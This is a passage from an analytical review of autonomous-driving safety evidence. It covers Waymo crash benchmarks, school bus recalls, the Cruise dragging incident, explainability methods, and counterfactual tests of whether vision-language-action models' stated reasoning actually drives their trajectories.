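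A comparison with human drivers should first match the roads. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo replies that its benchmark uses passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, weighted towards the places where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human injury rate in the benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The method doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. None of these cities gets much snow, so the results can't be carried over to winter in Minneapolis.

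NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for any injury to compensate. Without that correction, the human benchmark would fall to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on the correction. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its advantage in those categories look smaller than it is.

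The serious-injury figure has a different weakness. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Only three cases are confirmed, so if three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to about 90%.

Some of the benefit might come from Waymo cars driving empty between rides, with nobody inside to hurt. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, and that airbags open whether or not the car is occupied. The airbag result makes it unlikely that empty seats explain much. A stronger objection is that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo defends the average as the right benchmark for measuring its effect on current roads. A crash rate for sober, attentive drivers isn't available because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

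Company authorship is a fair reason for suspicion, but outsiders have now checked part of the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that IIHS researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. A simple calculation that accounts only for chance puts the reduction between 59% and 75%.

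The institute found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Its overall results varied more by city: 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. The institute relied on Waymo's mileage and the companies' crash reports, so only its analysis was independent.

Insurance claims are another source of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, done by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the overall driving population and 90% fewer than for recent cars with driver assistance. Together, these sources make it hard to believe that Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is a result of how crashes are recorded.

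### Tesla, China and fleets without mileage

An IIHS study counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, at the time a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, and 10 for Zoox. Nobody can tell whether those numbers are good or bad without knowing how many miles the cars drove, and Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types in driverless crashes, across every company that reports them, with the mix for human drivers. This can show where driverless cars are relatively weak, but not how often they crash. If a tenth of a fleet's crashes happen at intersections, that could mean one intersection crash a year or a hundred.

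Most of Tesla's record comes from Level 2 driver assistance. Tesla accounts for most of the Level 2 crash reports. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Even an exact crash rate would measure the car and its supervising driver together. A low rate might mean that the software drives well or that drivers keep catching its mistakes, and it also depends on where drivers choose to switch the software on. To assess Tesla's robotaxis, an outsider would need the number of driverless miles and the crashes that happened during them.

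At the human injury rate in Waymo's benchmark, only 0.8 million miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that a fleet does better than the human average on similar streets. A company that has driven that far could publish its figures now.

The American reporting order doesn't cover driving in China, so these data don't support any conclusion about Chinese fleets such as Baidu's Apollo Go. Waymo's results can't substitute for Chinese data, because they come from one company's cars, software and remote staff in a handful of American cities.

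### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, in Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, reasoning that other incidents were likely because Waymo's cars had driven so many miles.

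According to the recall report, Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. As a result, the software could treat a car waiting for a bus as an obstruction and drive it away to make room. Each part worked roughly as its designers intended, but together they sent cars past children. A search for broken components would not find this kind of functional insufficiency.

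Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17. It then filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

In a November 20 letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the Austin Independent School District in Texas counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. In one of those five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not have had the new software yet, since the rollout took until November 17.

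The district demanded that Waymo stop driving when children travel to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company on November 24 whether it had done so. Waymo refused to suspend service and considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that Waymo also cited its record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians when it announced the recall.

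That record is real, but it didn't address the district's concern, because none of these illegal passes appears in a table of crashes. Even if one pass in a thousand ended with a car hitting a child, there would be a 98% chance of no injuries in 24 passes. Waymo argued that its cars' sensors would still let them detect and avoid children during a pass. That may well make the true risk lower, but nobody can verify it from zero injuries in so few passes.

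Austin's total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says that on the morning of January 12 an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

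The software stopped correctly and sent the right query to remote staff, so it would have passed a test of the software alone. An assessment therefore also has to cover the remote staff and how the car responds to a wrong answer. Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, which suggests that people are a poor standard for this rule. A proper comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered, as well as the number they passed.

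On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a completed recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the software fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

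The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence that it failed than it sounds. The faulty release was on the road for about nine weeks of school, and roughly four times as many school weeks passed between the fix and the new inquiry. Even if the fix had halved the weekly rate of incidents, most of them would still have come after it. But halving the rate would be a poor result, since Waymo meant the fix to end the behaviour. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. To find out, it will need to separate repeats of the original mistake from incidents with other causes, such as wrong answers by remote staff.

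Two other recalls in 2026 concern decisions that the crash rates barely reflect. In May, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covered cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. A June NHTSA recall report (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways.

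### A second decision after the impact

Crash rates can also miss a bad decision made during a crash they count. On the night of October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. techyes (2023), in a copy of an article from The Verge, reports that the car dragged her 20 feet and that Cruise allegedly withheld video from regulators.

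A reference driver might also have hit the woman, since she landed in the lane with almost no warning. An assessor who considered only that first impact could reasonably excuse the car. But after stopping, the car had time to wait and instead decided to move again, which injured her further. Both decisions appear in the statistics as one injury crash.

Cruise's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over. That is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. A test that ends at first contact would not cover this decision. An assessor should continue the simulation after contact, with a person lying under the car where its sensors can barely detect them, and fail the car if it moves.

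## What explanations a driving system can give, and how people respond to them

Video of the Cruise crash in San Francisco would show the car pulling over, but not the misclassification that led it to do so. To find that, an investigator needs an explanation. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as information presented intelligibly as a reason, or part of a reason, for an event. An end-to-end system may not leave a readable log like Uber's, so researchers have developed other ways to find out why it acted, mainly saliency maps, counterfactuals, feature attribution and natural-language explanations.

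### Saliency maps and counterfactuals

A saliency map is a heat map laid over a camera image, with the brightest colours on the parts that most influenced the network's output. The usual method, which Omeiza and Kunze describe in *Explainability*, works backwards from the output through the network's layers to the image. In effect, it estimates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the steering or braking.

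The map can reveal that a network is steering by something irrelevant, such as a billboard. But it shows only where the influence came from, not how the network classified the object. A bright patch over Elaine Herzberg and her bicycle would look the same whether the network had classified them as a person crossing the road or as a cyclist riding along the next lane.

A counterfactual explanation shows whether changing the scene changes the decision. In an example that Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce, researchers removed a pedestrian from an image and the driving model switched from "stop" to "go", so the pedestrian must have been a cause of the stop. An unchanged decision is also informative. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the Uber car would have driven on whether or not Herzberg was in its data.

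Removing one object at a time fails when either of two objects would be enough to make the car stop. If a pedestrian is crossing in front of a car at a red light, the car will still stop if only the pedestrian or only the light is removed, so the test would suggest that neither mattered. Edited images can also contain smudges or odd textures that the network may react to.

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulate whole alternative drives. In their example, a self-driving car changes lanes after another car cuts in ahead and slows down. Their method rewinds to a moment before the lane change and simulates many ways the traffic could have continued. The self-driving car changes lanes in some of these simulations but not in others.

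Comparing the average results of the two groups gives the purpose of the manoeuvre, which was to arrive sooner. A simple classifier then finds the trigger, a slower car braking ahead, by checking which actions by other cars best predict the lane change. The method needs a model of how people drive and ranks causes by correlation. Gyevnar and colleagues found that it still worked with less accurate predictions, but they tested it in simulated scenarios. On real roads, a bad model of other drivers could produce a convincing but wrong cause.

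### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides the credit for a decision among the inputs. A popular method called SHAP uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For input *i* out of *n*, the value is

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. *f*(*S*) is the system's output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest have typical values. This is equivalent to switching the inputs from typical to actual one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the effect of switching each input.

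Suppose a system approaching a stopped car always brakes at exactly the required deceleration, *v*²/(2*d*), where *v* is its speed and *d* is the gap to the car. In a typical scene, it is travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 50 metres, so it brakes at 1 m/s². In the scene to be explained, it is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 25 metres, so it brakes at 8 m/s².

| Order of switching | Effect of speed | Effect of gap |
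|---|---|---|
| Speed, then gap | From 1 to 4, so 3 | From 4 to 8, so 4 |
| Gap, then speed | From 2 to 8, so 6 | From 1 to 2, so 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The two values add up to 7, the whole difference between the scenes. But they depend on the scene chosen as typical. If the typical speed were 20 m/s, the value for speed would be zero and the gap would account for the whole difference, even though the car did the same thing.

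Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a study in which Cui and colleagues applied SHAP to a car-following system trained by reinforcement learning. The system's five inputs were the gap to the car ahead and the forward and sideways speeds of both cars. It could slow down, keep its speed or speed up. Its training rewarded it for driving fast, keeping a safe distance and avoiding a collision. For all three actions, the gap and the two forward speeds had the most influence, while the sideways speeds had little.

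Atakishiyev and colleagues conclude that engineers could remove the sideways speeds from the system. That would make the system simpler, but could also make it less safe. While a car ahead stays in its lane, its sideways speed is close to zero and barely changes, so the calculation can't give it much importance. But when a car cuts in, its sideways movement is the first sign of danger. Engineers should therefore repeat the calculation on safety-critical scenarios before removing anything that looks unimportant on average.

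The five inputs in this study also have obvious meanings. But a camera image has millions of pixels, and dividing the credit among them produces something much like a saliency map, with the same weakness.

### Explanations in words

Explanations in words are the easiest kind to understand, but also the easiest to get wrong without anyone noticing. Atakishiyev and colleagues showed driving clips to Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about video. When they asked why a car was turning left in a clip where it was turning right, the model answered that the car was avoiding a collision with oncoming traffic. The same researchers found a similar problem with still images in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), where a related model, LLaVA, correctly answered ordinary questions about five scenes but failed on misleading ones.

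Both models were commenting on footage rather than driving, so they had no access to the actual reasons for the car's actions. Text from a vision-language-action (VLA) model does come from the system that drives, but evaluators still need to alter the text and see whether the trajectory changes before treating it as the reason for an action.

### Five questions to ask of an explanation

Researchers at the security company McAfee put a small black sticker on a 35 mph speed limit sign, and a Tesla Model S read the limit as 85 mph and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" could help a passenger step in. An assessor can ask five questions about that message.

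| Question | Answer for the 85 mph message |
|---|---|
| Is it true of the scene? (grounding) | No, the limit is 35 mph |
| Is it true of the action? (reasoning-action consistency) | Yes, the car is accelerating |
| Does it reflect the process that produced the action? (faithfulness) | Yes, the car accelerated because it misread the sign |
| Does it arrive in time to be useful? | Yes, if the passenger can still stop the car |
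| Can its user understand it? | Yes, if the passenger knows that 85 mph is wrong for that road |

The message is false, but it is useful because it faithfully reflects why the system acted. "Speeding up on a clear road" might correctly describe the scene and the action, but it would hide the fault. A developer who trains a system only to produce true, sensible-sounding sentences could therefore make its mistakes harder to find.

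Passengers can look out of the window to check what an explanation says about the scene and the car's action, but not whether it is faithful to how the system made its decision. Omeiza and Kunze note that researchers usually test faithfulness with measurements, for example by altering the input and observing the behaviour, and test usefulness by asking people. Research on driving has mostly relied on asking people.

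Explanations are hard to time well. *Incorporating Explanations*, by Atakishiyev and colleagues, reviews several studies of timing. Koo and colleagues found that constant explanations can overload a driver who shares control with the car. Haspiel and colleagues found that people prefer to hear an explanation just before the car acts, and Shen and colleagues found that people want one most in emergencies and near-crashes.

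Those last two preferences conflict in an emergency, because there is no time to explain before acting. At an ordinary speaking pace, "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" takes nearly three seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s covers about 42 metres. If the car braked only after finishing the sentence, it could hit the pedestrian. Even a few seconds' warning may be too short when a person has to take over. Huang and Pitts found that people reacted faster to a four-second warning than to a seven-second one, but took over less well.

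### Passengers, engineers and investigators

A passenger in a robotaxi can only keep riding, ask the car to stop or avoid the service next time, so a short message that helps with that choice is enough. An engineer needs far more detail, including about errors that did no harm. If the software mistakes a van for a bus, for example, the engineer should care even if the passenger doesn't, because the same weakness could matter elsewhere. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, add that insurers and regulators could use explanations to work out who was at fault.

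Investigators need a record that the system made at the time of a crash, as a thought experiment called the Molly problem illustrates. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when an empty self-driving car hits her, and nobody sees it. What should happen next? The problem came from a working group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. According to ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance*, the ADA Innovation Lab and the Technical University of Munich initiated it as an alternative to the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who gets hurt.

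Balcombe (2022) reports on a survey of 296 people aged 18 to 73. Of these, 97% expected a self-driving car's software to detect that the car had hit someone, 94% expected it to stop the car, and 97% expected it to warn other road users. Respondents also expected it to record a lot of information, most of which appears in the NTSB's reconstruction of the Tempe crash.

| What the software should recall | Share who expected it | Record from Tempe |
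|---|---|---|
| When it detected the person | 96% | 5.6 seconds before impact |
| Whether it detected them as a human | 91% | It never did |
| When it identified the risk of a collision | 93% | An emergency 1.2 seconds before impact |
| What it did to avoid the collision | 96% | Planned to steer right, then held back its braking |

An end-to-end system might not be able to fill in the second row, because it may never classify the person. Yet 73% of the respondents wanted to ban driving software without this kind of recall, and 88% wanted similar recall for near misses.

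The survey is better evidence of what people want than of what a law should require. Anyone could take it online, and three-quarters of the respondents favoured travelling in autonomous vehicles, so they may not represent the public. The questions Balcombe reports also don't mention trade-offs. If end-to-end systems turned out to crash less but explain less, some of the 73% might change their minds.

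### Plausible answers without looking

Research on driving questions suggests that if a language model wrote Molly's accident report from the car's video, the report would read well whether or not the video supported it.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on 20,498 questions, using clear images, 15 kinds of degraded image and completely black images. On one set of multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving, people got 93.3% right with clear images. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 59% right with clear images and 59.5% with black ones, while random guessing would have scored about 33%. Four of the seven models in this comparison lost at most 2.5 percentage points when the images were black.

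The models could answer without seeing the scene partly because the questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the image. Driving is also repetitive. In the dataset behind the benchmark, 78.6% of the answers about the ego vehicle's next movement were "going straight", so Xie and colleagues rebalanced the dataset. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score when it could see nothing. Another language model graded the answers, so a fluent guess could earn credit as if it were based on the image.

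When the question mentioned the problem with the image, such as snow or a camera failure, many models became less accurate, and some began to answer that they couldn't tell. The models had some ability to notice bad images but rarely used it unprompted, whereas a person who couldn't see the road would normally say so.

These models are old now, and the tests were part of the problem. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which presents a newer driving model, notes that many reference answers in existing benchmarks can't be inferred from the images, so a model can match them only by guessing.

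*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) presents DriveAnswer, a test that penalises guessing. It asks each question twice, once with enough images to answer it and once without. For example, a single photograph of a car may not show whether the car is moving. A model succeeds only if it answers correctly with the evidence and declines to answer without it. The main test used 2,830 such pairs.

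| Model | Correct with evidence | Declined without it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 69.5% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 49.3% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 44.1% | 13.7% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 41.0% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 29.3% | 8.6% |

On questions about motion, Qwen3-VL answered 83% correctly when it had the evidence, but it passed both halves of the test only 1% of the time. It almost always gave an answer, whether or not it had seen enough. It located everything it needed for about half of the motion questions, so finding the right objects was not enough to pass.

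Gemma and Qwen improved a lot after Nguyen and colleagues trained them on similar pairs. Both passed about 82% of the pairs and answered without enough evidence less than 2% of the time, so overconfident answering is avoidable in these models. But the training and test questions came from the same dataset and the same procedure for removing images, so the models may have partly learned to recognise that procedure. Both models are also small and open, and the test didn't involve driving. A better check would hide evidence in ways the models had never seen, such as behind a parked van.

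### How passengers respond to mistakes

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied what happens when a car drives well but explains its actions incorrectly. They recruited 232 people in the United States, with an average age of 23.6, partly through a pool of undergraduates. Each person watched nine simulated drives three times, with the same driving but a different explanation each time. The first version of the explanation was correct. The second gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as saying the car was braking for a cyclist when it was braking for a pedestrian. The third got both wrong, so the car might say it was merging right while it was braking.

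| Response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Chose to rely on the car, not drive themselves | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

All these differences were statistically significant. Satisfaction and confidence were each nearly half a point lower when the car announced an action that would have caused a crash than when it made a harmless mistake.

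Kaufman and colleagues found the drop in confidence surprising because the driving never changed, but it may have been reasonable. Uber's software also confused a pedestrian with a bicycle before the crash that killed Herzberg. If a car's explanations faithfully reflect how it makes decisions, a wrong explanation is evidence of a problem that could later cause a crash. The researchers wrote the mistakes in this experiment themselves, so the mistakes were not evidence about the car, but a passenger has no way to tell whether a wrong explanation comes from a real fault.

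The study had no version without explanations, so it can't show whether a correct explanation is better than none. Participants also watched the same drive three times, which probably made the mistakes easier to spot than on a real trip.

Keeping explanations vague may not make passengers feel safer, even when it hides the car's mistakes. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of explanation with 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Participants heard either abstract explanations, which hid every mistake in the car's perception, or specific ones, which could reveal that the car had misidentified something. People became more anxious when specific explanations revealed mistakes, but abstract explanations didn't make them feel safer than specific ones that revealed only a few mistakes.

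So vague explanations seem to have done little to improve participants' opinion of the car. But the study had only 39 participants, so it could have missed a small difference, and only two of them had been in an autonomous vehicle before. Passengers who ride every day might get used to errors such as calling a van a bus, or they might stop listening to the explanations altogether.

### Does trust follow safety?

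Omeiza and Kunze describe an earlier experiment that compared several types of explanation. Only people who heard why the car had *not* done something else made more positive comments about trust afterwards. They also did best on tests of what they had learned, except in near misses. Gyevnar and colleagues report that their explanations increased trust in autonomous vehicles, and that people rated them at least as highly as explanations written by humans.

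More trust in a car is good only if the car is trustworthy. The Tempe operator trusted her car too much, and a friendly explanation every few minutes might have made that worse. Kuznietsov and colleagues hope that explanations will help people match their trust to what a car can do. Kaufman and colleagues cite studies of other kinds of AI, some of which found that explanations reduced excessive reliance and others that they increased it.

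To find out whether explanations help people tell safe cars from dangerous ones, researchers need to vary the car's safety as well as its explanations. Suppose that without explanations, half of passengers are willing to rely on a safe car and half on a dangerous one. If explanations raise both figures to 70%, they have only made people more trusting. If they raise the figure for the safe car to 70% and lower it for the dangerous one to 30%, they have helped people tell the cars apart.

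In Kaufman and colleagues' study, the car drove equally safely in every version, but wrong explanations alone lowered people's confidence in its driving by 2.3 points out of 10. This suggests that fluent, accurate-sounding explanations may also raise people's confidence in a car that drives badly. A robotaxi company could check this before release by showing people safe and unsafe drives in a simulator, with and without the explanations it plans to use, and asking after each drive whether they would stay in the car.

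## Testing whether the stated reasoning drives the action

To test whether a VLA model's stated reasoning affects its driving, engineers change the written reasoning and see whether the plan changes. Checking that the two match isn't enough, because a model approaching a red light could write that it should stop but plan the stop from the images alone. Asking people whether they would stay in the car can't show whether the explanation affected the driving either.

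Developers try to make the stated reasoning affect how the car drives. For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA built training examples that tie each explanation to one driving decision and include only the causes of that decision. It excluded causes that appear in the recording after the decision, because they would not have been available to the model at that point. Such examples train a model to write sensible reasons, but the part that produces the trajectory may still make little use of those reasons.

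In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with and without written reasoning. The models could still plan well without the reasoning, and even without the images, but planning got worse when the researchers withheld other information that the models received as text. They proposed that the reasoning is a by-product of planning. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues object that comparing models with different training can't show whether a single trained model acts on the reasoning it has just written.

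### Replacing the text

In an intervention test, the model first writes its reasoning and produces a trajectory as usual. The tester then repeats the run with the same images, recent motion and random seed, but replaces the reasoning before the model produces its trajectory. Any change in the trajectory must come from the new text.

Replacing the text could itself disturb the model, so the tester first reinserts the model's original reasoning as a control. When Nguyen and colleagues did this for VLADriveBench, their benchmark for driving models that reason in words, Alpamayo's trajectories didn't change and ORION's moved by less than 2 millimetres.

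A model may also react to wording rather than meaning. Manalu and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning:

effect = *D*(edited, original) − *D*(paraphrase, original)

Here *D* is the average displacement between two of the model's own plans, not between a plan and a human driver's path.

Suppose the original text is "Stop for the pedestrian". Replacing it with a paraphrase, "Halt because someone is crossing", moves the plan by 0.3 metres on average, while replacing it with an edit that changes the meaning, "The road is clear, keep going", moves it by 0.9 metres. Subtracting the paraphrase's effect leaves 0.6 metres as the effect of the changed meaning.

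The subtraction can hide an effect because distances have no direction. If the paraphrase makes the plan 0.3 metres longer and the edit makes it 0.3 metres shorter, the result is zero, even though the two plans differ by 0.6 metres. The subtraction also can't distinguish a car that slows down when the text calls for braking from one that speeds up. VLADriveBench avoids both problems by recording whether the car's planned forward distance grows or shrinks.

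### Removing the object from the images

The reverse test erases the object that the model cites in its reasoning, then checks both the model's new reasoning and its new plan. The counterfactual explanations described earlier also erase an object, but they check only the new plan.

Manalu and colleagues identified the object from the model's reasoning, located it in every camera view and corrected its outline by hand. They erased it with an image editor that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded the scene if any trace remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for *Alpamayo-R1* and 104 for AutoVLA, which writes its reasoning and trajectory as one sequence.

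| New reasoning | New trajectory | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the object | Changes to fit the new reasoning | The text and the plan both respond to the object |
| Omits the object | Stays the same | The object didn't cause the manoeuvre, or another cause remains |
| Still cites the object | Changes | The plan responds to the images, but the text doesn't |
| Still cites the object | Stays the same | Neither responds to the object |

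In the scenes Manalu and colleagues tested, the new reasoning never cited the missing object, which is good evidence that these models base that part of their text on the images. The trajectories did not always match the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to "nudge right" around a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it should nudge left for a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how common such mismatches were.

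Even a perfect result on this test wouldn't show that the text controls the plan, because the images could have changed the text and the plan separately. Evaluators therefore have to combine this test with text replacement.

### ORION and the word "depicts"

VLADriveBench shows how badly agreement between stated reasoning and action can mislead. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator. Each scene contained one important feature, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a red light. Three language models labelled the action described in each reasoning text, and the researchers checked whether the car's next speed command fitted that action.

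ORION's driving matched its own text at least 74% of the time in every type of scene and at every distance. Alpamayo 1.5's match rate fell as low as 13% as it approached a stopped car. Much of Alpamayo's mismatch was in timing, because it slowed early and its text still prescribed braking after the car had reached a crawl.

When a pedestrian stood in the car's lane, ORION's text described things that weren't there in half to nearly three-quarters of cases, depending on how far away the pedestrian was.

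In a scene with an empty road and a green light, the researchers then replaced ORION's text with other passages. One was a passage that ORION had generated while braking, even though the text describes a clear road and recommends maintaining speed.

| Text given to ORION | Average change in planned distance over 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Its own text, put back | 0.00 m |
| The passage from when it braked | −0.43 m |
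| The same passage with its words shuffled | −0.42 m |
| "Depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| "Depicts", repeated 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian 10 m ahead | +0.19 m |
| Stop for a red light | +0.22 m |

ORION's plan clearly depends on the text, but not on its meaning. Shuffled words worked as well as coherent ones, and text about a pedestrian in the lane made the car plan to go farther. When the car drove with the pedestrian text in place throughout, its average speed rose from 6.5 to 8.2 m/s.

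The shuffled passage rules out the conclusion that ORION's reasoning mattered. Deleting the text alone might have suggested that it did, because the plan changed.

ORION's high agreement may also overstate how closely its text and plan are linked. Suppose a car's text calls for slowing or stopping in 10% of frames and its plan does so in 20%. Even if the two were unrelated, they would match in 74% of frames (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), because both usually call for the car to keep going. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) corrected for this chance agreement in ORION on 219 simulated routes. The text and plan disagreed in 23.8% of frames, which is 97% of the rate expected if they were unrelated.

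VLADriveBench did find a connection between ORION's text and the car's actions at low speed. When the text called for slowing, the car slowed in 181 of 224 cases, compared with 31 of 1,429 when the text called for accelerating. The two studies' results may differ because VLADriveBench used the text ORION wrote, while Zhang and colleagues started ORION's answer with "You should" and checked which verb was most likely to come next.

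### Telling Alpamayo that the road is clear

Alpamayo 1.5's plan did change with the meaning of the text. On the same empty road, text about a pedestrian or a stopped car shortened the distance it planned to travel in two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 metres, while text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres.

These changes are small in a single plan but add up as the car drives. With the stopped-car text in place at every step, the car was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Extra braking that puts the car 0.39 metres behind in two seconds would put it only about 3.4 metres behind in 5.9 seconds if it stayed constant. The effect grows because each new plan starts from the lower speed that the last one caused.

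On another route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four attempts while its text described obstacles that didn't exist, such as speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced this with text about a clear road, the model finished the route all four times. This is useful evidence that the text affects the driving, because the model wrote the harmful text itself.

The same influence is dangerous when the text falsely says the road is clear. The researchers placed an obstacle in the simulation and kept inserting text saying the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without that text, the car always stopped.

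| Obstacle | Runs in which the car hit it |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car in the lane | 0 of 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override the images when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when it dominates the view. There were too few runs to tell whether results differed between the two pedestrian positions. The difference between pedestrians and cars is probably real, since seven collisions in eight pedestrian runs and none in four car runs would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But visibility may not explain it, because pedestrians and cars differ in more than size. Varying the size and contrast of one kind of obstacle would better test whether visibility matters.

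A model that acts on its stated reasoning will also act on errors in that reasoning, just as the planner in Uber's Tempe software acted on a wrong classification. An assessor who finds that the reasoning controls the plan should therefore check how often the reasoning is wrong and whether the car can still brake when it is.

### Four models and five edits

VLADriveBench probably overstates the effect on Alpamayo. NVIDIA trained both Alpamayo models on real-road data, so CARLA's images differ from their training data and may influence them less than usual. ORION was trained in CARLA, so this doesn't apply to its results.

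Manalu and colleagues tested the Alpamayo models and AutoVLA on 349 recorded events from real roads, and AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from another real-road dataset. They made five kinds of edit and compared each edit's effect on the trajectory with the effect of blanking the cameras. The percentages here come from their average distances, with the paraphrase effect subtracted.

| Edit to the reasoning | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
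|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Rewrite the decision | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |

*AutoVLA's figures are for the 349 events.*

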